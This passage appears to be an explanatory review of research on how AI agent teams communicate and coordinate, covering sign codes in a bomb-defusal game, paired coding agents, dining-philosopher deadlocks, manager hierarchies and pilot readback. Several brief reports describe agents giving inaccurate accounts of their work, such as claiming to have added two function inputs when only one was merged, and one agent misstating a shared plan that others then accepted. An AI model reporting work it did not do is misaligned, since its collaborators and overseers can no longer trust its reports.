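| Outdated answer | Works out the answer for the bomb as it is now, although the cut will come later | 28% |
| Closed channel | Speaks to Deaf or makes hand signs to Blind | 19% |

Only 18 of the 771 lost games contained none of these. Every prompt opens with a table of what each of the three agents can and cannot do, yet some agents still named colours to Blind or waited for Mute to speak. Gemini relied on a missing ability in 13 percent of its losses, and every other model did so in at least 48 percent. The rate of guessed meanings doesn't follow the ranking in the same way. GPT-5.6-Luna, which came fifth, had the lowest rate, at 52 percent.

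These percentages would be more informative with a comparison to games that teams won. Li and colleagues have that comparison only for closed channels, which the simulator records automatically. That error occurred in 19 percent of losses and 11 percent of wins, so teams can make it and still win. The other four errors may also be common in wins.

### Morse, a letter grid and a misread table

Some teams found better codes than one sign per wire. In one game, Mute wanted to tell the others "two". It sent Deaf a single sign that stood for two, and it sent Blind two copies of another sign. Blind can't tell signs apart but receives a blank for each one, so it could count the blanks. The labelling instructions wrongly state that nothing from Mute reaches Blind.

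Three of the seven models used Morse code. In the game Li and colleagues show, a GPT-5.6-Terra team had a manual that named three wires in order. Mute spelled out GREEN ORANGE BLUE in 50 hand signs that stood for dots, dashes and breaks. Mute had not announced that it would use Morse or which sign meant a dot. Deaf recognised the pattern anyway, matched the colours to wire numbers and told Blind, and the team finished in three rounds.

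Mute took a risk that succeeded because Morse was already part of the two agents' common ground. Morse also includes a rule for where each letter ends.

A GLM-5.3-Flash team tried a different code and left that rule out. Deaf read out a five-by-five grid that gave each letter a row number and a column number, with I and J sharing a cell. Prisoners have used a similar grid to tap messages through walls, with a short pause between the two numbers and a longer one between letters. Mute replied with 138 signs, repeating a sign to show each number and putting separators between the letters. Deaf grouped the signs differently, taking every two runs as one letter, and got as far as TELLBLIN before losing track.

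A reader can easily lose track of how the numbers pair up. In an alphabetical grid, TELL is 4 4, 1 5, 3 1, 3 1. A reader who starts one number late gets 4 1, 5 3, 1 3, which is QXC. The two agents agreed on the alphabet but not on how to divide the message. In the next round, Deaf gave up on the grid and went back to asking one question at a time. The failed code delayed the team, but they still defused the bomb in round six.

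Another GPT-5.6-Terra team was less lucky. Mute gave each colour a number and sent the whole manual in 21 signs, as three pairs of counts: 4 and 4 for blue to blue, 2 and 3 for green to yellow, and 1 and 2 for red to green. The message was correct, but Mute had written down the numbering only in its private reasoning. Deaf took the pairs for positions in a letter grid and reported that they spelled THE. In the alphabetical layout they give THB, so Deaf seems to have changed that into an English word. Deaf spent the remaining rounds asking for more letters, and the team ran out of time.

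In both GPT-5.6-Terra games, Mute sent a code nobody had agreed on. Deaf could already decode Morse, but not a numbering that existed only in Mute's notes. Li and colleagues don't report how often teams that used Morse won, so one quick win doesn't show that Morse is generally the better choice.

### Advice, practice and time to talk

Li and colleagues gave a GPT-5.6-Luna team advice on communicating at three levels of detail, and none of it improved the team's results. The team won 41 percent of its games both without advice and with general advice to consider what the receiver can perceive. More specific advice, including a suggestion to agree on a small code before exchanging facts, lowered the win rate to 30 percent. A "playbook" that listed every channel by name and told Deaf to announce a code before anyone else moved lowered it to 21 percent.

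The advice made the teams more careful. Wrong moves fell from 62 without hints to 37 with the playbook, but the number of games that ran out of time rose from 66 to 134. The playbook's wording may be part of the reason. It recommends starting with signs for yes, no, hold and done, and adding others only when a message won't fit, which steers teams towards the code in which Deaf has to ask about one wire at a time. Li and colleagues tested the hints on only one model, so other models may respond differently.

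People seem to gain from settling on names first when they choose to do so. In *An Experimental Study of the Emergence of Human Communication Systems* (Galantucci, 2005), pairs of people steered figures through four rooms in a video game. They could communicate only with a pen whose lines drifted and faded, which ruled out letters and recognisable drawings. Nine of the ten pairs developed working signs, in 76 minutes on average. Four pairs interrupted the game to tour the rooms together and agree on a sign for each. These pairs needed 32 minutes on average, compared with 99 for four pairs that picked up signs as they played. In the pair that failed, one player used the same sign for the room they were in and the room they meant to enter next. These results are not a baseline for Sanzaru, because the players had hours and could lose a round without ending the game.

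AI agents also do better when they have time to discuss a code. In *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), one agent observes a sick alien and another knows the treatments. In the tight setting, they have 150 characters per round to save it. Some pairs could also talk between rounds about what had gone wrong, without using up their characters. These pairs invented codes such as "TONE6lg12 bell-ring", which stands for a sentence-long instruction about playing a gentle tone for 12 seconds. Under the tight limit, pairs generally failed without these discussions, and most attempts failed even with them. A Sanzaru team has no such break to talk, and it can't learn from a wrong cut because it gets no second chance.

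Building a code from feedback alone takes much longer than a Sanzaru game. In *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026), one copy of GPT-5.4 mini sent short strings of symbols to another, which had to pick the right object out of four. In one setting, agents with a private notebook got 55 percent right over the first 50 rounds, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The best combination of notebook and vocabulary reached 87 percent in games of 200 rounds. Sanzaru's Deaf has an advantage over these agents because it can explain a code in plain English. But Mute can reply only in signs, even when Deaf asks what a sign means.

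Stengel-Eskin and colleagues replaced one agent in a pair that had already agreed on a code. The newcomer saw the pair's earlier messages and the actions that followed, but not the discussions in which the pair had defined the code. Newcomers did better the more rounds they had seen. When they didn't understand a symbol, they asked about it, in messages as short as "P7?". They asked less often about codes they could work out from their parts, such as "12s" for 12 seconds.

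Li and colleagues tested only teams of identical agents. They expect mixed teams to have a harder time because different models may prefer different conventions. The newcomer experiment gives some idea of how mixed teams might do. Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model, never developed a code of its own under the tight budget. After watching a pair of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, it could use some of their codes, though much less successfully than the stronger newcomers.

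## Programming agents that share one code base

Programmers often change the same program at the same time. Each works on a separate copy, or branch, and merges the changes into the main version when they are ready. Version-control software, usually Git, combines changes to different lines automatically. If two people changed the same block of lines, it reports a merge conflict, which somebody has to resolve.

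A merge without conflicts can still break the program. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) describes a service that looks up prices in a database. One worker adds a cache, a temporary store of recent prices, and makes the update function clear the old price from it. Another worker adds a function that updates many prices at once but writes only to the database. The two changes merge cleanly. But if someone looks up a price of 100 and a bulk update then lowers it to 80, the next lookup still returns 100.

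Programmers try to avoid this by agreeing in chat who will edit which file and making promises about interfaces, the points where one person's code uses another's. A typical promise gives a function's signature (its name, its inputs and what it returns), so a colleague can write code that uses the function before it exists. Anyone who doubts the promise can open the other branch and read the function, and many teams also review and test each change before merging it.

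### Two agents, two features

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of AI agents some of the same tools. They started from 34 real changes to 12 open-source libraries and built a group of features around each change by writing others that people might have wanted at the same time. They also wrote tests for every feature and checked that a single version of the program could pass all the tests in a group. Pairing the features within each group gave 652 tasks. The features are small, averaging about 52 changed lines, but the researchers' own solutions to the two features conflicted in 77 percent of tasks.

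Two copies of a model each had one feature to implement and worked in separate sandboxes. They could edit and run code and send each other messages, which the software inserted into the partner's next prompt, but neither could see the other's code. A program then merged the two sets of changes. If Git found a conflict, the program tried keeping both agents' lines, and if that failed, a small model tried to resolve it. A pair succeeded only if the merged code passed the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent implemented both features.

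| Model | Tasks solved by one agent | Tasks solved by two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) |

Across the five models, pairs solved 46 percent fewer tasks than single agents. (The paper's abstract gives the average loss as 30 percent, but the larger figure follows from the counts.) The loss was greatest on tasks of medium difficulty, partly because the success rate can't fall much on tasks that a single agent almost always fails. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 69 percent with two agents to 47 percent with three and 30 percent with four.

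### What chat changed

Agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages. Among GPT-5 pairs, chat raised the share of tasks that passed after a plain Git merge from 14 to 20 percent. But after the grading program had repaired the remaining conflicts, the pairs passed 28 percent of tasks with or without chat. The average across all five models was 17.1 percent with chat and 17.6 percent without. Chat mostly prevented conflicts that the program could fix anyway, although on a real project someone would have had to fix them.

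Pairs that sent a plan in the first turn also ran into conflicts less often, 29 percent of the time compared with 52 percent for the others.

One pair of agents worked on Jinja, a Python library for filling in templates. Jinja has a function that groups items, such as users by city. One agent had to add an option to treat "CA" and "ca" as different, and the other an option to reverse the order of the groups. Both options belonged in the function's signature, which lists its parameters. The agents exchanged ten messages totalling more than 3,000 words, almost all about which lines each would edit. The first agent correctly said that its option should be off by default. The second reported a signature in which that option was on by default, neither agent corrected this, and the task failed.

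Khatua and colleagues conclude that agents can coordinate where to edit but neglect what the code should do. Their prompt may have encouraged this. It included the instruction "You must prevent any merge conflicts" and another to divide files by line ranges, but none to agree on names, inputs or default values.

### How a renamed function broke a program

In another task, the agents had to change a function that opens a file in a text editor.

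1. The function, edit_file, takes the name of one file. Agent A renames it edit_files, rewrites it to handle several files and tells Agent B.
2. Agent B writes that it will continue from the code it can see, which still has edit_file.
3. B builds a command by putting the file name inside quotation marks. This is fine for one name, and B's copy still contains the old function, so nothing there looks wrong.
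4. After the merge, B's code receives a list of files. The whole list goes into the command as if it were one long file name.
5. The computer finds no file with that name, and the program stops with an error.

Both messages were accurate. B's message showed that it was still working from the old signature, so A had a chance to correct it. But A didn't paste the new function's first line into the chat, B didn't ask for it, and neither agent tested the two changes together.

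### Broken expectations and promises

To find out why pairs failed, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each a cause.

They attributed 42 percent to expectation, meaning that one agent had clearly said what it was doing and the other carried on as if it weren't happening. The renamed function fits this description. In another run, Agent A was writing a pattern to recognise GUIDs, a type of identifier, and warned Agent B that the merge would conflict if B added the same code. B said it would add the complete section, including A's part. B's pattern left out the curly brackets, the merge kept B's version, and the tests failed. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) comments that a human colleague would be unlikely to ignore such a warning. That may be true, but the study included no human pairs for comparison.

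Another 32 percent were failures of commitment, in which an agent broke a promise or made one that its partner couldn't check. One agent promised to add two inputs to a function and later reported both as done, but the merged code had only one. The remaining 26 percent were failures of communication, such as an agent asking "Which approach would you prefer?" and getting no answer. These shares come from 21, 16 and 13 runs, so another sample could easily change their order.

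Khatua and colleagues hypothesize that agents discount their partners' reports because developers train models to doubt claims they can't verify, which makes sense with users who may mislead them. But the commitment failures seem to show the opposite problem, since agents believed false reports. An agent that can't see its partner's code has no good way to decide which messages to trust.

The rare pairs that coordinated well wrote specific messages. Some agreed on who would do which part, and both confirmed it. Others divided a file by exact line numbers. In some runs, one agent proposed two complete plans, each stating what both agents would do, so its partner only had to pick one.

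### Has the gap narrowed?

In May 2026, CooperBench (2026) reran the benchmark with GPT-5.5 and gave the agents a shared Git repository, so they could fetch each other's code. A single agent solved 56 percent of tasks and two equal partners solved 51 percent, a much smaller gap than GPT-5 had in the first study. A team with a lead agent that combined the work solved 61 to 62 percent. The model, the repository and the software running the agents had all changed since the first study, so it is hard to say which narrowed the gap. The software clearly matters, because on about 50 tasks with a simpler agent program, GPT-5.5 solved 56 percent alone and 42 percent in pairs.

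Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Relic* that 183 of the benchmark's 652 tasks were defective or ambiguous. In one group, the task description called an input "compress" while the tests called it "compression". In another task, which involved the same move from edit_file to edit_files, the second feature's tests still depended on the old function. Without the defective and ambiguous tasks, single agents did better than equal partners and worse than teams with a lead. On 47 tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, one agent solved 26 and two equal partners solved 13, still half as many.

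In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on two kinds of task they wrote. In one, two requests call for competing edits to the same code, although a single solution can satisfy both. In the other, two pieces of code have to share an interface.

| Claude Opus 4.8 | Competing edits | Shared interface |
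|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents with a shared message file | 20% | 63% |
| Two agents, best messaging setup | 32% | 77% |
| Two agents with messages and each other's full request | 56% | 83% |
| Two agents working one after the other | 54% | 77% |

The agents usually discussed the right code, and in 59 percent of conversations about competing edits they reached a concrete agreement on names, signatures or who would edit what. But agents had to check for messages themselves, and did so mainly at the start and end of their work. They left about a third of the messages unread, and read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit. In 53 percent of failures on the shared-interface tasks, the code merged cleanly but its two halves had mismatched names, signatures or data formats.

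Seeing the partner's full request helped a great deal, and any agent that could send messages could have pasted its own request into one. However, the prompt in that setting also told the agents to solve both problems together. In 15 percent of those conversations, one agent did all the work and the other withdrew.

Agents can use accurate messages that arrive in time. Xia and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write code that used a function while a script changed that function elsewhere. The merged code failed in 105 of 108 runs. Giving the agent a short, correct description of the finished change beforehand rescued 89 of the 108 runs. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) reports that frontier models scored zero on its tasks when they weren't told of a partner's change. When told of the change, the frontier models adapted every time, and a small model adapted 60 percent of the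 time.

These studies used tasks chosen to make agents collide, so they don't show how often collisions happen on real projects. Xia and colleagues also had agents redo 417 pairs of changes that people had already merged into Django, a web framework. Only one of 834 runs produced a failure that came from combining the two changes. Developers and reviewers may have made those changes compatible before merging them, which would hide any earlier collisions.

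Larger teams can do better than a single agent on longer projects. In Du and colleagues' main experiment, eight agents completed 16 percent of the required groups of tests, compared with 8 percent for one agent, but used about 13 times as much text. In one case, the eight agents accepted 168 changes but merged only two pull requests, which are formal proposals to add changes to the main version.

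### Promises that a partner can run

Software should be a good field for agents to check each other's work. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls it an exception among fields of work because programs can verify the results and errors surface quickly. In the original CooperBench experiment, agents couldn't open each other's branches, so they had to rely on what they were told. The GPT-5.5 pairs with a shared repository could, but in 72 percent of their failures the submitted code was so broken or incomplete that no tests could run. Running the combined program once would have exposed many of these failures. Access also caused a new problem in 32 percent of tasks, where both agents submitted identical code, often because they had copied each other's work until only one feature was left.

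CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) tried replacing promises with tests. Two agents worked one after the other, and the first left a small program that checked whether its feature still worked. The second had to keep that check passing while adding its own feature. On 14 tasks in which the second agent often broke the first one's work, the number of successes rose from 5 to 8, and all three gains came from preventing such breakage. On each of two other sets of tasks, there was one fewer success with the check. The samples are small, and the team ran each setting only once.

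Du and colleagues found a similar effect with rules that earlier teams of agents wrote, such as requiring current test results before approving a change to an interface. New agents passed 25 percent of test cases without the rules, 35 percent when they received the rules as text, and 41 percent when the software also enforced the rules.

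## Message rounds and chains of command tested on agent teams

Meetings usually have a chair and an order of speakers, and in most organisations some people can tell others to redo their work. To test whether rules like these help AI agents, several research teams have kept the model the same and changed how its copies talk to each other.

### Five philosophers and five forks

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) used a puzzle from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra about programs that share resources. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. To eat, a philosopher needs both the left fork and the right one. If all five pick up the left fork at the same moment, they reach a deadlock, in which each waits for a neighbour who is also waiting.

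In DPBench, each philosopher is a copy of the same model. On every turn it sees who holds the two forks beside it, then takes the left or right fork, puts down what it has, or waits. When all five acted at once without messages, Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in 90 percent of runs, Llama 4 Maverick in 77 percent, Grok 4.1 in 70 percent, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55 percent and GPT-5.2 in 25 percent. A program that picked its actions at random deadlocked in 13 percent. Five copies of one model with the same instructions and the same view of the table tend to reach for the same fork at once, while random players seldom all do the same thing.

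When the philosophers took turns, GPT-5.2, Gemini and Llama never deadlocked, since each philosopher could see which forks the others had already taken. Claude still deadlocked in 60 percent of runs and Grok in 25 percent, mostly because they kept waiting until time ran out, which the benchmark also counts as a deadlock.

### One round of messages and three

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then kept Gemini 2.5 Flash, went back to simultaneous action and changed the rules.

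| Rule | Runs | Deadlocks | Meals per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 30 | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages | 30 | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds before each action | 20 | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds before each action | 20 | 5% | 0.53 |
| No messages; predict what the neighbours will do | 20 | 5% | 0.59 |
| No messages; sometimes wait before taking a fork | 20 | 0% | 0.28 |
| No messages; even numbers take the right fork first, odd numbers the left | 20 | 0% | 0.73 |

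In the first round, no agent has heard from the others, so identical agents tend to announce identical plans. If all five say they will take the left fork, they know there is a problem but not who should give way, and if they all switch to the right fork, they are stuck again. A second round lets someone suggest that a particular philosopher wait, and a third lets the others accept before anyone touches a fork. Hasan and BusiReddyGari offer a similar explanation, that one round is too few for the agents to settle on different roles, though they didn't test it separately. Agents with three rounds did what they had said only 76 percent of the time, but that was enough to prevent every deadlock.

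The single round may have had another problem. Hasan and BusiReddyGari describe its messages as coming before the action, but the prompt they print has agents give the message and the action in the same reply. If the software worked that way, the first messages arrived after every agent had chosen a fork.

The rule about odd and even numbers produced the most meals and needed no messages, because it settles in advance who gives way. With five philosophers, it sends some neighbours to the same fork, so three philosophers get a fork on the first turn and two get nothing. On the second turn, two of those three find their other fork free and eat.

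Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, rather than the model's capability, decides whether agents coordinate. Their results don't support so strong a claim, because the five models ranged from 25 to 90 percent under identical rules, and the researchers tested the longer discussions and added instructions on only one model. Newer models also deadlocked in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), where philosophers acted in a random order without messages. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10 percent of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30 percent and GPT-5.4 in 53 percent. Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 17 percent, but its philosophers never ate.

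### Plans that came too late

*AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested networks of 4, 8 or 16 agents in which each agent can write only to its neighbours. All the agents send their messages at the same time and read the replies in the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, each agent gives a final answer, and the network succeeds only if all the answers are consistent with each other.

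The five tasks come from the theory of distributed computing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's networks always agreed on a single value, 0 or 1, and elected a single leader 96 percent of the time. But they succeeded only 40 percent of the time at choosing a group of coordinators with at least one in every connected pair and none unnecessary. Agreeing on a value is probably easy for copies of one model because they tend to make the same choice, as when they all reach for the same fork. The other tasks require neighbours to choose differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, solving 80 percent of tasks, while networks of 100 copies of the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash solved almost none.

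Grötschla and colleagues read transcripts to find out why networks failed. Agents repeatedly settled on a strategy with too few rounds left to carry it out, or followed one they had never told their neighbours about. In one run, eight copies of o4-mini had to split into groups so that no two neighbours shared one. An agent called Henry opened with "PRIORITY: 42. Please reply with your priority number." Henry meant that agents should choose their groups in order of priority, but didn't say so. Several neighbours guessed the idea and sent numbers. By the time Henry had collected them, it was the last round and other agents had already announced groups on their own. Three of those agents later chose a different group from the one they had announced.

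The other fault was that agents generally believed what their neighbours told them. Four copies of o4-mini, all connected to one another, had to choose coordinators. Three of them had worked out the layout and agreed on a plan with three coordinators. In the last round, the fourth, Jeremy, wrote that the others had no links among themselves and that Jeremy alone should coordinate. Douglas and Stephen accepted this, although each had a list of its own neighbours that contradicted it. Danielle noticed the contradiction but had no round left in which to object, and kept to the old plan, in which Danielle was the one agent that didn't have to coordinate. Only Jeremy volunteered, so the links among the other three had no coordinator at either end.

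A message can also be true when an agent sends it and become false later. Kyle and Dorothy, two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to find partners, and in the second round each told the other that it was pairing with someone else. Both pairings fell through, but neither agent wrote to the other again, and both finally reported that they had nobody left to pair with.

Agents sometimes caught each other's mistakes. One agent, Kayla, saw that two neighbours had both picked Group 4 and warned each of them without being asked. Kayla could find that conflict by comparing two messages, whereas Kyle had to suspect that an old message was out of date. The rules did not require agents to confirm a plan or report a change, which people in radio and control-room work have to do.

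### Proposals and agreements

Even with enough rounds, somebody has to propose a joint plan and the others have to accept it. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and GPT-4 agents talk while sharing a limited resource. Players pick apples from six trees. The apples grow back, but a tree that loses its last apple disappears. A bot keeps picking without restraint, and the software removes more apples at random. People can send ten-second voice messages, and agents can write up to 50 words. Each message must belong to one of six types: information, a question, the sender's own plan, a proposal for the group, making an agreement, or discussing one.

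People and agents both mostly shared information. People asked more questions, while agents used more of their messages to announce their own plans. Few messages from either were proposals, agreements or discussions of agreements. People had to press a different key for each type of message while playing, so they may not have labelled their messages carefully.

People kept far more apples and trees than the agents, even when the people couldn't talk. The agents tended to use up everything by the end of the game. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that people held back from picking the last apples on a tree. If so, they already shared a sensible habit and had less need to agree on one. Talking helped the agents more than it helped the people, but the agents still did worse. The agents ran on GPT-4, which is an old model. The people were told to collect as many apples as they could for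 themselves, so a team with a common goal may talk differently.

Agents can also mishandle the promises they do make. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) deals with chats among several parties, where only the recipient of a promise should be able to cancel it. Smaller models kept promises that the recipient had already cancelled. Larger models, and models that reason before answering, dropped a promise when anyone told them to. Nearly all of them took the promise up again when a bystander told them to. The remedy was to tell agents who may cancel a promise and have them record whether it still stands.

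### A manager who can send work back

A chain of command gives one party the right to reject another's work. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested that right on teams of agents writing business reports about gaming laptops. In each team, a researcher collects specifications and customer reviews, an analyst looks for patterns, a writer drafts the report, a critic checks it against the sources, and a manager passes the work along. The manager of the hierarchical team can send work back with instructions up to twice per report, while the manager of the flat team can only comment.

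Each kind of team wrote one report on each of 43 laptops. The researchers filled the roles at random from five models and used the same assignment for both reports on a laptop. The same five models then scored every report from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Flat team | Hierarchical team |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 4.72 | 4.62 |
| Clarity of writing | 4.45 | 4.36 |
| Hedging words per 1,000 words | 3.3 | 5.0 |
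| Text processed per report (tokens) | 49,370 | 74,781 |

The flat team's advantage had an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 0.42 for usefulness and 0.34 for clarity, where *d* is the average difference between paired reports divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The scores vary so little that a difference of less than a tenth of a point produces these effect sizes.

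The study's strongest evidence comes from the drafts. Before the manager stepped in, the hierarchical team's first draft was no different from the flat team's report in length, vocabulary or hedging. When the manager demanded a revision, the writer typically kept 88 percent of the draft and added about two more hedging words, such as "may" and "could", per 1,000 words. The 11 runs where the manager sent nothing back showed no measurable harm. Agachan and colleagues think that the writer treats criticism it can't verify as a cue to comply rather than as information to act on, so it softens its claims.

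People were less sure which reports were better. Two raters compared 20 pairs without knowing which team had written which report. One preferred the flat team's report in 14 of 20 pairs and the other in 7 of 19, for a total of 21 of 39 choices. The teams also differed in more than the right to reject work, since the hierarchical manager read the whole record and the flat manager read only the latest contribution.

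According to the study's abstract, authority also improves quality when the manager can verify the work, but the experiment contains no such case. Nearly every report had the laptop's specifications right, so a manager with authority had almost no factual errors to correct.

### Working in a fixed order

In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) reports more than 25,000 runs with eight models and teams of 4 to 256 agents. The tasks were invented business problems, such as planning a company's move to a new security system. Another model scored the solutions on a scale from 0.25 to 1. The two score columns below come from different tests and aren't comparable.

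| Protocol | How the agents organise | 8 copies of GPT-4.1 mini | 16 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns roles, and the others work in parallel | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | Agents work in a fixed order, read all finished work so far, and choose a role or pass | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | All announce a role at once, then all make a final choice | 0.510 | not reported |
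| Shared | All choose at once, using a record of roles from earlier tasks | 0.503 | not reported |

The sequential protocol beat the fully independent one by 44 percent, with a very large effect size (*d* = 1.86). It beat the coordinator by 14 percent with Claude and by about 12 percent with DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. These comparisons use only a small part of the 25,000 runs, with 120 tasks per model in the three-model test. Many of the other runs tested factors such as team size, and teams of 256 agents did no better than teams of 64.

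Broadcast, which is close to the single round of messages at the philosophers' table, did barely better than no messages at all. Agents that announce their plans simultaneously can't take each other's plans into account until everyone has spoken, while agents working in a fixed order can each respond to work that already exists. The programming agents that shared a code base also did much better working one after another than side by side with a message file. But 16 agents working in sequence need 16 steps, while a coordinator's workers can all write at once.

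Dochkina argues that only strong models benefit from choosing their own roles. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 when it chose its roles and 0.574 with fixed roles, while GLM-5 scored 0.519 when it chose and 0.574 with fixed roles. The evidence for this claim is weak because the differences are small, and GLM-5 still gained from the sequential protocol, in which agents also choose their roles. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that produced the 44 percent result, gained from it too. All the scores come from AI judges, and the smallest team had four agents, so the study doesn't show that any of these teams beats one agent working alone.

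### Where the studies disagree

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams with single agents. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and team structure with the same tools and prompts, and gave a team and a single agent the same total number of steps. On average, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents, but the results differed enormously between tasks.

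| Task | One agent | Team with a central coordinator | Team of equals in discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | 0.631 | 0.609 |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 0.629 | 0.621 | 0.664 |
| Web research | 0.318 | about the same | 0.347 |
| Fixing software | 0.522 | 0.506 | 0.494 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 0.568 | 0.282 | 0.332 |

Agents can easily split a financial question, with one reading company filings while another reads the news. In the Minecraft task, each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. When a team did the task, the coordinator gave the lookup to one agent and an inventory check to another, though only the third agent's work was necessary.

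Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for agents under a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures. Teams failed whole tasks only 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents, and error amplification didn't significantly predict performance once the researchers controlled for other factors.

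The studies seem to contradict each other about hierarchy partly because they give the agent in charge different jobs. Kim and colleagues' coordinator divides the work and combines the results, which helps when the parts are independent. Dochkina's coordinator assigns roles before work begins, and the workers can't see one another's results. Agachan and colleagues' manager mostly gives opinions on finished prose. In the CooperBench rerun, a lead agent combined code that tests could check, and its team did better than a team of equals. Agachan and colleagues cite two earlier studies that fit this pattern, in which flat teams did better at social reasoning and layered teams did better at questions with short, checkable answers.

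That doesn't explain everything, because Kim and colleagues found no gain from coordinators in fixing software, which tests can also check. They found that a team stops helping once a single agent scores about 45 percent, because a strong agent leaves little to improve and the overhead of coordinating remains. Yet CooperBench's single agent was already above that threshold, and the team with a lead agent still did a little better. The newest models in Kim and colleagues' main comparison were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the threshold may have moved since. Dochkina's claim that stronger models gain more from freedom is about how a team organises itself, so it doesn't settle whether a strong model needs a team.

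The evidence is more consistent for rules about timing than for rank. Agents did better when they could see another agent's choice or finished work before making their own, whether through three rounds of messages or a fixed order. For shared resources, a rule about who goes first can also coordinate agents without discussion. Extra rounds are less useful when agents never question what they hear, and Jeremy's network had a correct plan until its last round.

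## Radio readback and control-room talk

Pilots have to read back the instructions they hear, unlike the agents in the network experiments, and the controller has to check each readback and correct any mistake. *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009) calls a pilot's wrong repetition a readback error and a controller's failure to notice it a hearback error. A misheard number goes uncorrected if both errors happen, or if the pilot never reads the number back.

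### Long messages and missed errors

In *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (1993), Cardosi examined 47 hours of tape from eight American centres that handle aircraft between airports. Pilots repeated 71 percent of the 3,576 clearances in full and 12 percent in part. They answered 6 percent with only an acknowledgement such as "roger", which gives the controller nothing to check. They didn't answer 3 percent, and the controllers had to repeat those.

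Pilots made only 27 readback errors, fewer than one per hundred clearances, but the error rate rose with the amount they had to remember. Cardosi counted "fly heading 090" as one piece of information and "turn left heading 090" as two, because the pilot could also turn the wrong way. Pilots incorrectly read back 0.4 percent of clearances with one piece, 0.7 percent of those with three and 1.4 percent of those with four. Clearances with five or more pieces made up less than 5 percent of the total but about a quarter of the errors, which implies an error rate of roughly 4 percent.

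In one long clearance, a controller told a pilot to descend to 17,000 feet, gave an altimeter setting of 2997 (the air pressure needed to read altitude correctly) and asked for a speed of 200 knots. The pilot read back 300 knots and a setting of 2977. The controller corrected the setting, which the pilot had read back last, but missed the speed error.

Prinzo and her co-authors, who studied 51 hours of similar traffic from 2006, found wrong or transposed items in 4 percent of readbacks. Their rate may be higher because they sampled only busy periods and scored readbacks in finer detail. Errors became more common once a message covered two or more topics, such as altitude and speed. The researchers advise controllers to cover at most three topics at a time and to give a route in a separate message. About two-thirds of the readbacks left something out, nearly always a word like "point" in a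 radio frequency.

Tapes can't prove that longer messages cause the errors, since controllers may send longer messages in harder situations. Experiments are better evidence. In one that the Flight Safety Foundation (1998) summarises, the complexity and format of a clearance both affected how well pilots remembered it.

Controllers in Cardosi's study missed 3 of the 27 errors. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) covered the frequencies that guide aircraft in and out of airports. It found that about 1 percent of readbacks were wrong and that controllers missed or did not correct 40 percent of those errors. Across the two studies, controllers caught between 60 and 89 percent of readback errors, though the higher figure is based on only 27 errors.

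People also let some mismatches pass because they have other ways to tell what is going on. In one exchange, a pilot tried to correct the flight number the controller was using, but the controller missed the correction and the two carried on with different numbers. The controller could still recognise the pilot's voice and see the aircraft's position and altitude. An agent that has only the text of a message can't check it in these ways.

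### How much readback helps

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that receivers misread 5 percent of messages and that readback catches 80 percent of the misreadings. Out of 1,000 messages, 50 go wrong, readback catches 40 of them, and 10 remain. The error rate falls from 5 percent to 1 percent. If *m* is the share of messages misread and *c* is the share of misreadings that readback catches, the share of errors left is

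*m* × (1 − *c*) = 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01

Readback catches a misunderstanding only if the checker can notice it. Suppose a person writes "descend 1,000 feet" to an agent flying an aircraft at 5,000 feet, and the agent reads back "descending to 1,000 feet". The person would probably notice the mistake. But if a second copy of the same model compares the readback with the written instruction, it may misread the instruction in the same way and approve the descent.

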